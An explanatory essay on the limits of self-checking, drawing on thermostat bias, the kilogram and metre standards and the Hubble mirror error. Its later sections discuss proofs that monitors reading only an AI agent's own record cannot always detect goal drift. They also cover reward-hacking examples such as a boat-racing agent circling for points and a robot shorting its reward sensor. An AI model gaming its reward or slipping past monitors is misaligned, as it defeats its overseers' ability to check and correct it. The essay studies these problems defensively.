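# The limits of self-checking: when an agent's own reference standards or meanings go wrong

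## How a system checks itself against a standard

In self-checking, a system compares its own state, output or belief with a standard that it also holds. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the number on its dial. A computer recomputes a checksum, a short number derived from a file, and compares it with the copy it stored when the file was good. People do this too. A singer checks a note against a remembered pitch, and a bookkeeper checks an entry against an accounting rule.

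The dial setting, the stored checksum, the remembered pitch and the rule are all reference standards, the things a system compares against. Any of them can go wrong. A number can change in memory, a remembered pitch can drift, and a word in the rule can change meaning after the rule is written. A system ordinarily catches its mistakes by running the check. When the check itself uses a faulty standard, it is not obvious whether the system can notice the error or what outside help it would need. The problem arises in metrology (the science of measurement), computing, epistemology, the philosophy of language, psychology and, more recently, work on AI systems.

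### The loop

Control engineering, which deals with holding machines and processes at a desired state, gives a plain account of a self-check. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook, starts with a household furnace. The resident chooses a reference temperature, or setpoint. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a controller subtracts this measurement from the setpoint to get the error. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve, and the furnace runs until the reading is slightly above the setpoint. The controller then shuts the valve, the house cools until the reading is slightly below the setpoint, and the cycle repeats.

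A self-checking loop has a standard, a measurement, a comparison and a correction. The correction changes the world until the discrepancy is gone, so if the discrepancy was spurious, the loop leaves the world in the wrong state.

Engineers like feedback because nobody has to know the disturbances in advance. The same chapter works through a simplified cruise control for a car. Without feedback, a 1% uphill grade slows a car set for 65 miles per hour to 60. With the feedback strength the chapter assumes, the same hill slows the car by about 0.05 miles per hour. That calculation assumes the speedometer is exact. If it reads 2 miles per hour low, the same equations show that the car goes 1.98 miles per hour faster than it should. Feedback divides the effect of the hill by 101 but passes on 100/101 of the speedometer's error, and stronger feedback would pass on even more of that error.

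### A thermostat that reads two degrees low

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and cooling control (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), gives 20 °C as the conventional winter thermostat setting. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C, but its sensor reads 2 degrees low. When the room is at 20, the sensor reads 18, so the controller computes an error of 2 degrees and runs the furnace until the sensor reads 20. The room is then at 22, and the controller keeps it there because the measured error is zero.

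Write *r* for the setpoint, *T* for the true temperature, *b* for the sensor's bias (here −2) and *e* for the error that the controller computes. The sensor reads *T* + *b*, so when the loop settles:

*e* = *r* − (*T* + *b*) = 0, and therefore *T* = *r* − *b* = 20 − (−2) = 22.

A simple on-off thermostat only keeps the error near zero. Many controllers add integral action, which means they accumulate the error over time and keep adjusting until none is left. Stanford's lecture notes *Integral action* show that in a stable loop of this kind with a constant setpoint, the error converges to zero. This happens whatever the value of *b*, so a settled error of zero carries no information about the bias. The error before it settles does not reveal the bias either, because a room at 19 degrees with a sound sensor and a room at 21 degrees with the faulty one both produce an error of 1.

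A second thermometer would expose the fault. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), a field study in a house, reports a similar case. With the air conditioning off overnight, the thermostat's reading hardly moved, while the readings from other sensors in the house changed by a couple of degrees. Such a disagreement shows that at least one instrument is not tracking the house's temperature, but not which one. The researchers had a further reason to suspect the thermostat, which responded very slowly when no fan was moving the air.

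The other way to find the bias is to know how much heating the room should need to stay at 20 degrees. In the simplest heat-balance equation that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, a room at a steady temperature loses heat in proportion to the true difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the furnace, the sun, the people and the appliances together replace that heat. The University of British Columbia's page *Heating (and Cooling) Buildings* gives a loss of 0.36 kilowatts per degree of difference for one old house. If it is 5 °C outside and the furnace supplies all the heat, holding that house at 20 degrees takes 15 × 0.36 = 5.4 kilowatts, and holding it at 22 takes 17 × 0.36 = 6.12 kilowatts.

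| | Sound sensor | Sensor reading 2 °C low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setpoint | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Sensor reading | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Error computed by the loop | 0 | 0 |
| Sound second thermometer | 20 °C | 22 °C |
| Heating needed at 5 °C outdoors | 5.4 kW | 6.12 kW |

The extra 0.72 kilowatts is weaker evidence than a second thermometer, because an open window could also explain it. The discrepancy also disappears if an engineer estimated the house's heat loss from the thermostat's own past readings, with an allowance for the steady warmth of people and appliances. The sensor's bias then makes that allowance 0.72 kilowatts too low, so the model predicts 6.12 kilowatts for a room that the sensor puts at 20. The model helps detect the bias only if the information about the house came from a source other than the suspect sensor.

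### Where the fault can lie

The biased sensor is one of several possible faults, which need different remedies. The standard itself may also change. If a memory fault or a child turning the dial changes the stored setting from 20 to 25 degrees, the loop holds the room at 25 with an error of zero.

Some sensor failures are more obvious than a small bias. *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021) simulated a thermostat stuck at 0 °C, the bottom of its range, and the controller overheated the zone at the maximum capacity allowed. That fault is visible in the loop's own data, since the heating runs at its limit and the reading never rises. The recorded reading can also be wrong when the sensor is fine. In the house described in *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning*, the thermostat occasionally went offline, and the manufacturer's online service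 kept supplying the last reading it had received. Automatic fault detection may still miss a biased sensor. In *Development of FDD-ON*, which presents a standard vocabulary listing 469 types of fault in building systems, Chen, Fricke and colleagues (2026) complain that most detection algorithms describe symptoms only as deviations from a baseline or a setpoint. A biased sensor in a working loop produces no deviation from the setpoint in its own readings.

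The comparison itself can fail even when the setpoint and the reading are both right. For example, a controller that subtracts them the wrong way round will heat a hot room. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, can fail in a subtler way. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines "state drift" as an agent acting on a stale or incomplete version of a fact when the established or updated version is present in the text the model is working from. Better retrieval does not fix this, because the right fact was already in the text.

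Finally, someone has to state the standard in some terms, and a system can follow those terms without serving their purpose. If a controller reads a stored "20" as degrees Fahrenheit when it was meant as Celsius, it will let the house cool to about −7 °C, even though the number is intact, the sensor works and the subtraction is correct. The Pearson chapter describes a thermostat set to 68 °F in a living room near a roaring fire, which can leave someone in the study uncomfortably cold. The resident wanted to set the temperature of the house, but the loop controls the temperature of only one spot on a wall. The chapter also repeats an old story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch was dangerously hot.

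Losing a standard and losing its meaning are different failures in AI agents too. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses "commitment drift" for cases where the goal is missing from the later text that the model works from, and "binding drift" for cases where the goal and the object it concerns are both still present but the link between them fails.

These places can overlap. One could also describe the thermostat's low reading as a fault of meaning, since in that loop "20" now refers to a room at 22 degrees. Whether there is a fault at all depends on what the number was supposed to refer to. If the dial were marked A to F and the resident turned it until the room felt comfortable, a constant bias of 2 degrees would not be an error.

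### Standards that define and standards that answer to something

A standard can define what counts as correct, or it can be meant to match something independent of it, in which case it can be wrong. Philosophers have argued over this difference mostly through the example of the standard metre. From 1799 the French authorities kept a metal bar in Paris as the standard, and in 1889 an international conference adopted a new one, kept at nearby Sèvres. In section 50 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that the standard metre in Paris is the one thing that we can say neither is nor isn't one metre long. He added that this gives the bar no remarkable property and only marks its role in measuring. Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, sets out the reasoning that would support the remark. If "*x* metres long" means "*x* times as long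 as that bar", then calling the bar one metre long amounts to saying that it is as long as itself, which is uninformative.

The logician Saul Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity*. He asked why the stick would not be one metre long if it is 39.37 inches long and inches have their own standard. He distinguished giving the meaning of a term from fixing what it refers to. Someone can pick out a certain length using the accidental fact that a particular stick has that length at a particular moment. From then on, "one metre" names the length, not the stick. It therefore makes sense to say that the stick would not have been one metre long if someone had heated it at that moment. On this account, the stick has a special role only when the reference is fixed. If it later shrinks, it is less than a metre long.

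Pollock (2004), in *Wittgenstein on The Standard Metre*, observes that Wittgenstein's remark about the standard metre puzzles many philosophers, and Müller cites Pollock for the view that it is true in one sense. Müller argues that Wittgenstein used the remark only as an illustration and never affirmed it. According to Salmon, Kripke later qualified his own example, conceding in lectures in 1986 that the metre stick is not a "pure case" of fixing a reference by description.

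The more useful part of Müller's paper for self-checking concerns what happens when the bar changes. Suppose it falls off a table, bends, and ends up 0.1% shorter. If the bar defines the metre no matter what, then it is still correct, and the distance from London to New York has grown, along with the speed of sound and the length of every 2-metre pipe. Metrologists would not accept this. They made copies from the start and compared them with one another, and such comparisons showed that the 1889 prototype had shrunk by 0.5 micrometres (the kilogram prototype, which had the same legal standing, has a similar history). The law named one bar as the standard, but in practice metrologists checked it against a network of other bars and methods.

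A standard can be purely defining, as Müller shows with an example adapted from Wittgenstein's colour sample for "sepia". The members of a cult must wear sepia bracelets, and "sepia" means whatever colour the cult's sample has. When the sample fades, the members conclude that their bracelets have changed colour and buy new ones. By the cult's rules the sample is not wrong, because it defines sepia and there is no independent colour it has to match.

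### What "corrupted" and "from inside" mean

Corruption is a change in a reference standard, or in the machinery that applies it, that nobody with the authority to change it intended. A change in a standard counts as corruption only if the standard was meant to track something. The bent metre bar is corrupted because people meant it to preserve a particular length, but the faded sample is not, because it had no such purpose.

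A standard can track a person's choice rather than a fact of nature. The temperature stored in a living room's heating controller, for example, is meant to record what the resident chose. If the resident chose 20 degrees and a memory fault changes the stored number to 25, the standard is wrong. But 25 is correct if the resident decides on it. The controller stores the same number in both cases, so the number alone can't be used to determine how it got there.

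"From inside" means using only the system's internal record. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, defines that record as every input, state, output and log that the system can read. The thermostat's reading of the room is therefore inside, although the room is not part of the thermostat. A thermometer in the resident's hand is outside until it is wired to the controller. If the controller logs the furnace's output and the outdoor temperature, the clue of the extra 0.72 kilowatts is also inside, even if the controller never uses it. The algebra above shows only that the error signal cannot reveal the bias; the full record might still reveal it. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if two situations leave identical records but the goal has drifted in only one of them, a monitor confined to the record cannot be right about both.

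In asking about self-checks, we assume that rooms have temperatures and that most instruments work most of the time. The argument therefore doesn't depend on general scepticism about the external world. A sceptic asks whether any experience could show that there is a room at all, which more thermometers cannot settle. Li and colleagues make a similar restriction formally by counting only "admissible" runs, those that the stated assumptions about a system's deployment allow. Such assumptions easily allow for a sensor that reads 2 degrees low, and a resident with a sound thermometer can find that error in a few minutes.

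## Measurement standards that turned out to be wrong

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single metal cylinder, the international prototype of the kilogram. The cylinder is 90% platinum and 10% iridium, about 39 millimetres high and 39 across, and is kept in a safe at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in Sèvres, outside Paris. All other kilogram weights got their values from the prototype, directly or through intermediaries, so they could not provide an independent check on it, as a second thermometer can for a biased thermostat.

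### How a kilogram passes from one weight to another

*The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) describes the hierarchy of mass standards. Metrologists at BIPM compared the prototype with a few official copies kept in the same safe, then compared those copies with the national prototypes, which are also copies. Kubarych and Abbott explain that the United States' national prototype is a cylinder called K20, which periodically goes back to BIPM for recalibration. Stainless-steel weights are lower in the hierarchy. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of such comparisons connects it to the definition.

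Each link in the chain is a weighing on a balance, which measures only the difference in mass between two objects. If the upper weight has the assigned value *V* and the lower one is heavier by *d*, the laboratory gives the lower one the value *V* + *d*. Careful weighing makes *d* more accurate but doesn't correct *V*, so an error in *V* carries over in full to every weight further down the chain.

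BIPM used the prototype kilogram as little as possible, to protect it from wear. Opening the vault takes three keys, each held by a different official. Because of this caution, nobody could compare anything with the object that defined the kilogram for decades at a time.

### Fifty micrograms

In the first round of checks on the national prototypes of the kilogram, from 1899 to 1911, BIPM left the international prototype in its safe and compared the national ones with the average of a group of copies that agreed with one another. Apart from one badly damaged cylinder, only two had changed by as much as 50 micrograms. A BIPM history later extrapolated from such results that the definition of the kilogram would be stable to one part in 100 million, or 10 micrograms, for 10,000 years.

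By 1939 metrologists suspected that the international prototype kilogram had lost some tens of micrograms. The clearest evidence that it and its copies had diverged came from the third round of checks, from 1988 to 1992. Davis plots the results for the six official copies and one other BIPM cylinder. Six of the seven had gained mass relative to the prototype, most of them by about 50 micrograms in a century. Of the 27 other prototypes in that round, 22 had also gained mass relative to it.

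An obvious explanation is that the prototype had lost atoms, but nobody could express that loss in kilograms, because the kilogram would have shrunk along with the cylinder. Davis's graph sets the prototype at exactly 1 kg on every date, as the definition requires. As with the bent metre bar, any change in the standard would have shown up as a change in other things. If 50 micrograms of metal had worn off the prototype, an unchanged copy would have appeared to gain 50 micrograms.

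During the third round, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM, decided that the definition referred to the prototype just after BIPM's standard cleaning and washing. A dirty prototype could therefore weigh more than a kilogram, but one that had lost metal through wear would still, by definition, weigh exactly a kilogram after cleaning.

Suppose we set aside the definition of the kilogram and ask whether the prototype or a copy physically changed. Let *k* be the change in the prototype's mass since 1889 and *c* the change in the copy's. Weighing them against each other shows that *c* − *k* = 50 micrograms. The copy may have gained 50 micrograms, the prototype may have lost 50, or the copy may have gained 25 while the prototype lost 25. Each additional copy adds one equation and one unknown, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.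 The whole collection could also drift by the same amount without any weighing revealing it, because the differences in mass would stay the same.

The disagreement between six copies and one prototype is good evidence against the prototype only if the copies do not share a cause of error, and these copies shared an alloy and a safe. Davis adds that nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism for the copies steadily gaining mass or for the prototype losing it. CIPM's *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram* (1993) refers to the "fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" from the comparisons. It asked laboratories to develop independent methods of monitoring the prototype. That request would have been odd if the prototype had been a purely defining standard, like the cult's sepia sample. In practice, metrologists wanted the prototype to preserve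 a mass, and they thought it might be failing to do so.

### The drift that BIPM's own comparisons missed

After 1992 the prototype and its official copies went back into the safe. BIPM calibrated other countries' weights with a set of about ten working standards, which it compared with one another and recalibrated against whichever members seemed most stable. In 2014 it took the prototype out again to prepare for a new definition of the kilogram. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that all the working standards had lost mass since 1992, and that the unit BIPM had been maintaining was off by 35 micrograms. Because the standards were lighter than their assigned values, the masses BIPM measured with them were too high.

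*Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that the individual standards had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms. BIPM had noticed the standards drifting apart but not the drift they had in common. Comparing the standard that lost 88 micrograms with the one that lost 18 shows a difference of 70, but not the 18 that both had lost.

Repeated weighings in the 2014 campaign typically agreed to within about 0.4 micrograms. This agreement showed that the balance was consistent, but it could not show whether the assigned values were right. BIPM knew that its standards might be changing, and by 2013 it had raised its estimate of the resulting uncertainty from 2.3 to 7 micrograms, but the actual offset was five times the larger figure.

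Agreement between laboratories also did not rule out a shared error. BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (2014) describes a comparison of steel kilograms among national institutes and takes their agreement as evidence that mass measurement had been uniform worldwide since 1992. It had been fairly uniform, but institutes whose standards BIPM had recently calibrated would have inherited part of BIPM's error. The comparison did contain a hint of this error, because the institutes' average was about 10 micrograms below BIPM's value, the direction to expect if BIPM's values were too high.

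The prototype was correct by definition, so the working standards were formally the ones in error in 2014. Physical evidence also pointed to them. The prototype and its six official copies had moved relative to one another by only about 1 microgram on average since the previous round. Stock reports a similar result for a cylinder that the French Academy of Sciences had kept in Paris, unused, for the same 22 years, so the agreement was probably not due to storage in the BIPM safe. The working standards that BIPM had used most often had also lost the most mass, and Stock suggested that handling had worn them down. That explanation rests on a record of how often each cylinder had been used, which is a different kind of evidence from a weighing. The older 50-microgram divergence did not continue after 1992, but it remains unexplained.

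Because of the 35-microgram offset, BIPM had to correct certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013. The offset also mattered a good deal for the experiments on which the new definition of the kilogram would depend. For most purposes, though, it is negligible. The uncertainties that national institutes claim for calibrating a 1 kg weight run from 28 to 1,850 micrograms (CIPM, 2015).

### From a cylinder to a constant

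The new definition of the kilogram uses the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The constant's unit combines the kilogram, the metre and the second. Since the metre and the second are defined separately, choosing a number for the constant also fixes the kilogram. According to Stock, physicists first measured the constant as accurately as possible in terms of the old kilogram, and the measured number then became exact by definition.

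An error in the first step would have changed the size of the kilogram, so the mass committee wanted at least one measurement with an uncertainty of no more than 2 parts in 100 million. The 35-microgram offset is 3.5 parts in 100 million, enough to spoil such a measurement if the laboratory had calibrated its kilogram against BIPM's uncorrected standards. The risk of such an error was a major reason for taking the prototype out of the safe, and the CIPM afterwards recommended correcting the affected measurements.

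The new definition of the kilogram took effect on 20 May 2019. Stock, Davidson and Fang explain in *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition* that every national institute can now in principle produce its own kilogram, for example by balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force or by counting the atoms in a silicon crystal. The prototype's mass can now be measured like that of any other object, so if it loses 50 micrograms, a laboratory with a good enough experiment can detect the loss.

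These experiments can be wrong too. Laboratories agreed to use a shared "consensus value" for the first years after the change, rather than each relying on its own result. BIPM's *Mass metrology* says this arrangement lasts until the scatter between their results is consistent with the uncertainties they claim. The constant cannot wear out, but a laboratory's apparatus can have an undetected error, and comparing laboratories again raises the question of which one is wrong.

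BIPM still needs metal cylinders for everyday work. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) attributes the earlier losses to wear and describes a scheme that divides the cylinders into three groups with very different amounts of use. BIPM uses one of these groups only once every five years. If wear depends on use, the masses of the frequently used cylinders should now drift away from those of the rarely used ones, so a balance can detect a loss that used to be common to the whole set.

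### A mirror polished to the wrong template

Unlike the kilogram's tiny errors, which built up over decades, the error in the Hubble Space Telescope came from one mistake in assembling a piece of test equipment, and it was about ten times the tolerance for the mirror. NASA launched the telescope on 24 April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. 70% of a star's light was meant to fall within a circle of 0.1 arcseconds in radius, but the actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault to the telescope's 2.4-metre primary mirror, which was too flat towards its edge.

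The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had shaped Hubble's mirror in a feedback loop like a thermostat's. Opticians reflected light off the surface to compare it with a template, polished away the discrepancy and measured again. The template was a device called a null corrector, which adjusts the test light so that a mirror of the intended shape gives straight, evenly spaced bands of light and dark. Perkin-Elmer designed a new type for Hubble, the reflective null corrector, with two small mirrors and a lens. It was appealing because engineers could calculate the template's exact shape from the dimensions and spacing of the three parts, but the spacings had to be accurate to within 10 micrometres.

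The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the allowed error. The assembly records are missing, so NASA's board of investigation had to reconstruct the most likely sequence. Technicians set the lens position with a metal measuring rod, bouncing a focused beam off its polished end. A cap with a small hole kept the beam centred. The top of the cap had a non-reflecting coating, but a patch near the hole had broken away, and the beam apparently reflected from the bare patch instead of the rod. The board repeated the procedure and found the mistake easy to make.

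The technicians then found that the adjusting screws would not move the lens far enough to meet the rod, so they added spacers. This discrepancy was the first evidence against the standard, and they resolved it by altering the equipment to fit a bad measurement.

After that the loop worked very well, and the finished mirror matched its template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the test laser's red light, better than the contract required. But it differed from the intended shape by about 0.4 of a wavelength, nearly 30 times as much, because polishing the glass to match the template had copied the template's error into it.

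Eastman Kodak made a backup mirror for the same telescope, and it too matched its templates to better than 0.014 of a wavelength. The board had every reason to believe that the Kodak mirror was the right shape, but the Perkin-Elmer mirror was badly wrong despite practically the same test result. Kodak had used two different kinds of null corrector, while Perkin-Elmer relied on one.

### The tests that Perkin-Elmer discounted

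Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that showed the error before the Hubble telescope flew. One was the inverse null corrector, built to imitate a perfect mirror. Technicians swung it under the reflective null corrector at the beginning and end of each test sequence to check the alignment. The interference bands should have been straight, but they were curved, and no adjustment straightened them. The other was the refractive null corrector, an older type made only of lenses, which opticians used in May 1981 to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. The bands across the rest of the mirror were visibly curved, but the procedure did not require anyone to look at them. When several people analysed a photograph of those bands in 1990, they got an error of 0.4 of a wavelength.

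| Instrument | Accuracy, in wavelengths | What it showed | How Perkin-Elmer treated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective null corrector | Supposedly 0.01; actually wrong by about 0.4 | Mirror correct to 0.014 | "Certified" |
| Refractive null corrector | 0.02 | Mirror wrong by 0.4 | Less precise, so unreliable |
| Inverse null corrector | 0.14 | An error in the reflective null corrector | Blamed on lens spacing in the inverse corrector itself |

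The accuracy figures for the second and third instruments come from analyses made for the 1990 investigation. In 1981 the engineers had some reason for doubt, because the inverse corrector was very sensitive to alignment and they thought it probably had a spacing error of its own. It did contain an error, but one far too small to account for the curved bands. NASA points out that the two instruments' results agreed with each other and disagreed with the reflective corrector's, which indicates that the reflective corrector was at fault.

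Perkin-Elmer wrongly assumed that a less precise test could not reveal an error in a more precise one. An instrument accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength can detect an error of 0.4, even though it cannot confirm that a mirror is accurate to 0.01. But once the company had decided that only the reflective corrector was accurate enough, it treated each contrary result as evidence against the instrument that produced it. This was easier to do because engineers called the reflective corrector "certified" and the other two instruments "uncertified", although nobody had defined the terms and the board could not find any record of the certification.

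Because of how the work was organised, people who might have read the evidence differently did not see it. Some members of the division that made the mirror were deeply concerned about the conflicting data, but the matter went no higher than the division's manager. The designers of the test equipment did not follow how it was being used. The programme was over budget, behind schedule and threatened with cancellation, and when an advisory group suggested simple tests for a gross error, management did not seriously consider them. It was reasonable to object to testing the whole telescope at full accuracy, which would have cost about as much as the optical assembly, but a much cruder test would have been enough to find the error.

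Perkin-Elmer had designed the reflective corrector so that anyone could remeasure its spacings at any time. But for the Hubble version, the company made a longer measuring rod in one piece, and the rod no longer fitted into the assembled device. Nobody remeasured the lens position until 1990, when the investigators found the corrector still at the top of its test tower. They made a new lightweight rod and confirmed the 1.3-millimetre error to within 0.1 millimetres, ten times coarser than the original tolerance.

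## Why a system's own records may not reveal the error

Perkin-Elmer had test results showing that the Hubble mirror was wrong, but explained them away. A system can also be ready to act on any sign of a fault but have no such sign in its records. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in AI systems whose goals may have drifted, though nothing in the proof is specific to AI.

### Two situations, one record

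Suppose two possible runs of a system leave exactly the same internal record, although the goal has drifted in only one of them. These runs are an indistinguishable pair. Suppose also that the monitor, meaning whatever checks for drift, reads only that record. It then receives the same input in both runs and gives the same verdict. Since the correct verdicts differ, the monitor is wrong about at least one of the runs.

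Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record, because each gives the same verdict in both the sound run and the drifted run, and so does any vote among them. A more sophisticated monitor does no better, because the proof puts no limit on what the monitor can compute. Randomizing the verdict only divides the errors between the two runs. If a monitor reports "no drift" with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in the sound run and *p* in the drifted one, so its two error probabilities always add up to 1.

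A system's goal can drift while everything inside the system stays the same. Li and colleagues distinguish the goal's representation inside the system from what that representation refers to in the environment, which can change even if the representation does not. Their example is a coding agent, an AI program that writes and installs software, whose task is to update a particular online service. The agent can reach the service only through an alias, a name that the network translates into the address of an actual service. In one environment the alias leads to the intended service, and in the other it leads to a different one. The agent's program, its inputs and every response it receives are the same in both. It therefore sends the same update, gets the same confirmation and writes the same log, even though it has updated the wrong service in the second environment.

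Authenticated information about the service's identity would remove the pair. For example, the agent could ask for a cryptographic certificate that only the intended service holds.

### When added information is enough

Li and colleagues also state exactly when adding information to the internal record solves the problem. A monitor that reads both can be right about every admissible run (one that the deployment assumptions allow) if and only if any two admissible runs with the same record and the same added information also have the same correct verdict, drift or no drift.

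If two runs share *σ* and *Z* but differ in *Y*, they are a new indistinguishable pair, and the earlier proof applies to them. If no such runs exist, each combination of *σ* and *Z* has only one verdict, so a complete list of combinations and their verdicts would be a perfect monitor. This shows only that the list exists, not that anyone can compute it or that *Z* is practical to obtain.

When a thermostat reads 2 degrees low, its log records extra heating. An accurate sensor in a house with an open window could produce the same log, so the log alone can't distinguish the two situations. The resident can tell them apart by ruling out open windows and other unexplained heat losses, and comparing the log with an independent figure for the house's normal heat loss. An accurate second thermometer would also distinguish them. But if the second thermometer might also read 2 degrees low, it could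 show 20 degrees in both situations, and the resident still couldn't tell which was true.

Adding an observation can eliminate a pair of situations that produce the same log, and so can narrowing the range of situations the monitor has to handle. Ruling out open windows, for example, adds nothing to the log, but it still requires information from elsewhere, since the log does not show that the windows are shut.

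### How much this proves

If an indistinguishable pair exists, the result is nearly trivial, because a function gives only one output for each input. All the difficulty is in showing that the pair exists for the system in question. Li and colleagues say this explicitly and add that a goal does not produce such a pair merely because people set it from outside the system.

The alias example requires the two services to give identical responses. If the wrong service reported a different version number, the record would differ and a careful monitor could catch the mistake. A more plausible pair would be a live service and a test copy that engineers had built to behave exactly like it. For some tasks, no such pair exists. When a program checks a mathematical proof against fixed rules, the record contains both the proof and the rules, which is enough to determine whether the proof follows them.

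The proposition also doesn't show that the missing information has to come from a person, since a certificate or a thermometer can supply it. The paper's title calls human judgment a "structural requirement", but that claim rests on a further premise that only people or institutions have the authority to set or revise the goal.

The proposition rules out a monitor that is right about every admissible run, but an imperfect monitor can still be useful. Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography entry, which can look complete, with authors, title, journal and year, even if the cited paper doesn't exist. Someone who reads only the citing paper can't tell whether it does. An audit they cite found that, early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. A checker that passed every paper without reading it would be right about 276 of those 277 papers and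 would catch no fabrications. A statistical detector could do better if fabricated entries tend to look different from real ones, but it would still fail on a fabrication that looks exactly like a real entry.

Li and colleagues accept that such detectors can give useful guarantees for narrower classes of drift if the labels are reliable and the assumptions about the data are sound. But a detector that monitors only the inputs also can't detect when the correct answers change while the mix of incoming cases stays the same.

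### When the reward is wrong

In reinforcement learning, one can calculate the loss this kind of error causes. An agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, which is its reference standard. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the reward the agent receives differs from the one its designers intended. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that found it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another is an imagined house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

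The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities with which each action leads to each state, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function. If *s* is a state, its true reward is *Ṙ*(*s*), a number from 0 to 1. The corruption function *C* for that state turns the true reward into the observed one:

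*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)).

The corruption function *C* turns every true reward into 1 in the shower, where the sensor fails, and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. The result is called a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise because the agent can average out noise by visiting a state many times, while the shower gives the same false reward on every visit.

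"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much more true reward the agent could have collected if it had known everything about its environment. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst strategy.

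An agent can't tell from its records which rewards are corrupt if two different worlds would produce the same records. Suppose the true reward is 1 in some states and 0 in the others. In a second world, the true rewards are reversed, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the first. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so the time it spends in good states in one is time spent in bad states in the other. In at least one of these worlds, it collects on average no more than half the reward available at each step, while an agent that knew the truth could go to a good state and collect nearly all of it. A robot that distrusts the reward from the shower and bakes cakes instead has the same problem, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

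### Treating the reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can fail as badly as an ordinary one even if it uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, rather than trying to maximise it. Such an agent would stay out of the shower if it learned that the shower's reward was false. The proof uses assumptions that should make the task easy: the number of corrupt states is limited, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. The result holds even if at most two states are corrupt. In some classes of environments, the worst-case regret of both agents averages 1 − 1/*n* per step in the long run, where *n* is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

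The agent fails because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. It typically picks the observed reward value it considers the best sign of a high true reward, then goes to a state with that value. If that state is corrupt, its true reward may be zero. This is a worst-case result for environments chosen to produce it, so it does not imply that such an agent usually fails. It does show that an agent can correctly treat observed reward as evidence of true reward and still lack the information it needs.

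### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If a robot's sensor gives a false reward in the shower, the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from that faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another. The robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

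Their simplest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state may give false information about itself and about the other state. Suppose the agent observes a reward of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2.

| | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
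| Ordinary feedback | (0, unknown) | (unknown, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of rewards. That pair could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and the agent knows they aren't, so it can conclude that the true rewards are 0 and 1. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could both be 1 if state 1 is corrupt, or both be 0 if state 2 is corrupt. The agent can rule out only the case in which both observations are wrong.

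The example works because the two states agree. If state 1 gave the pair (0, 1) and state 2 gave (1, 1), the agent would know that one of them was corrupt but not which. The general theorem handles this case by requiring more observers. Suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true rewards, and its average regret falls to zero over time, if it can observe each state's reward either from a state that is guaranteed to be sound or from more than 2*q* states. With 2*q* + 1 observers, at least *q* + 1 give the true value, so the majority is right, but with only 2*q* the vote can be tied.

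This is consistent with the argument about indistinguishable pairs, because the agent combines its own record with an assumption, either the limit *q* or a guarantee that some state is sound. These assumptions rule out the situations that would otherwise form a pair. Everitt and colleagues point out that without them, the agent could not distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all the states are corrupt in a consistent way. BIPM's working standards illustrate how such a limit can fail. A majority vote among ten standards can tolerate four bad ones, but by 2014 every working standard had lost mass.

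Whether a real agent meets the condition depends on how it learns. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has one observer per state, so it meets the condition only if that state is sound. An agent that can bring its experiences back to a laboratory for a supervisor to evaluate has a sound observer if the laboratory is free of corruption. An agent that learns what people value from stories can learn about almost any state from many different places.

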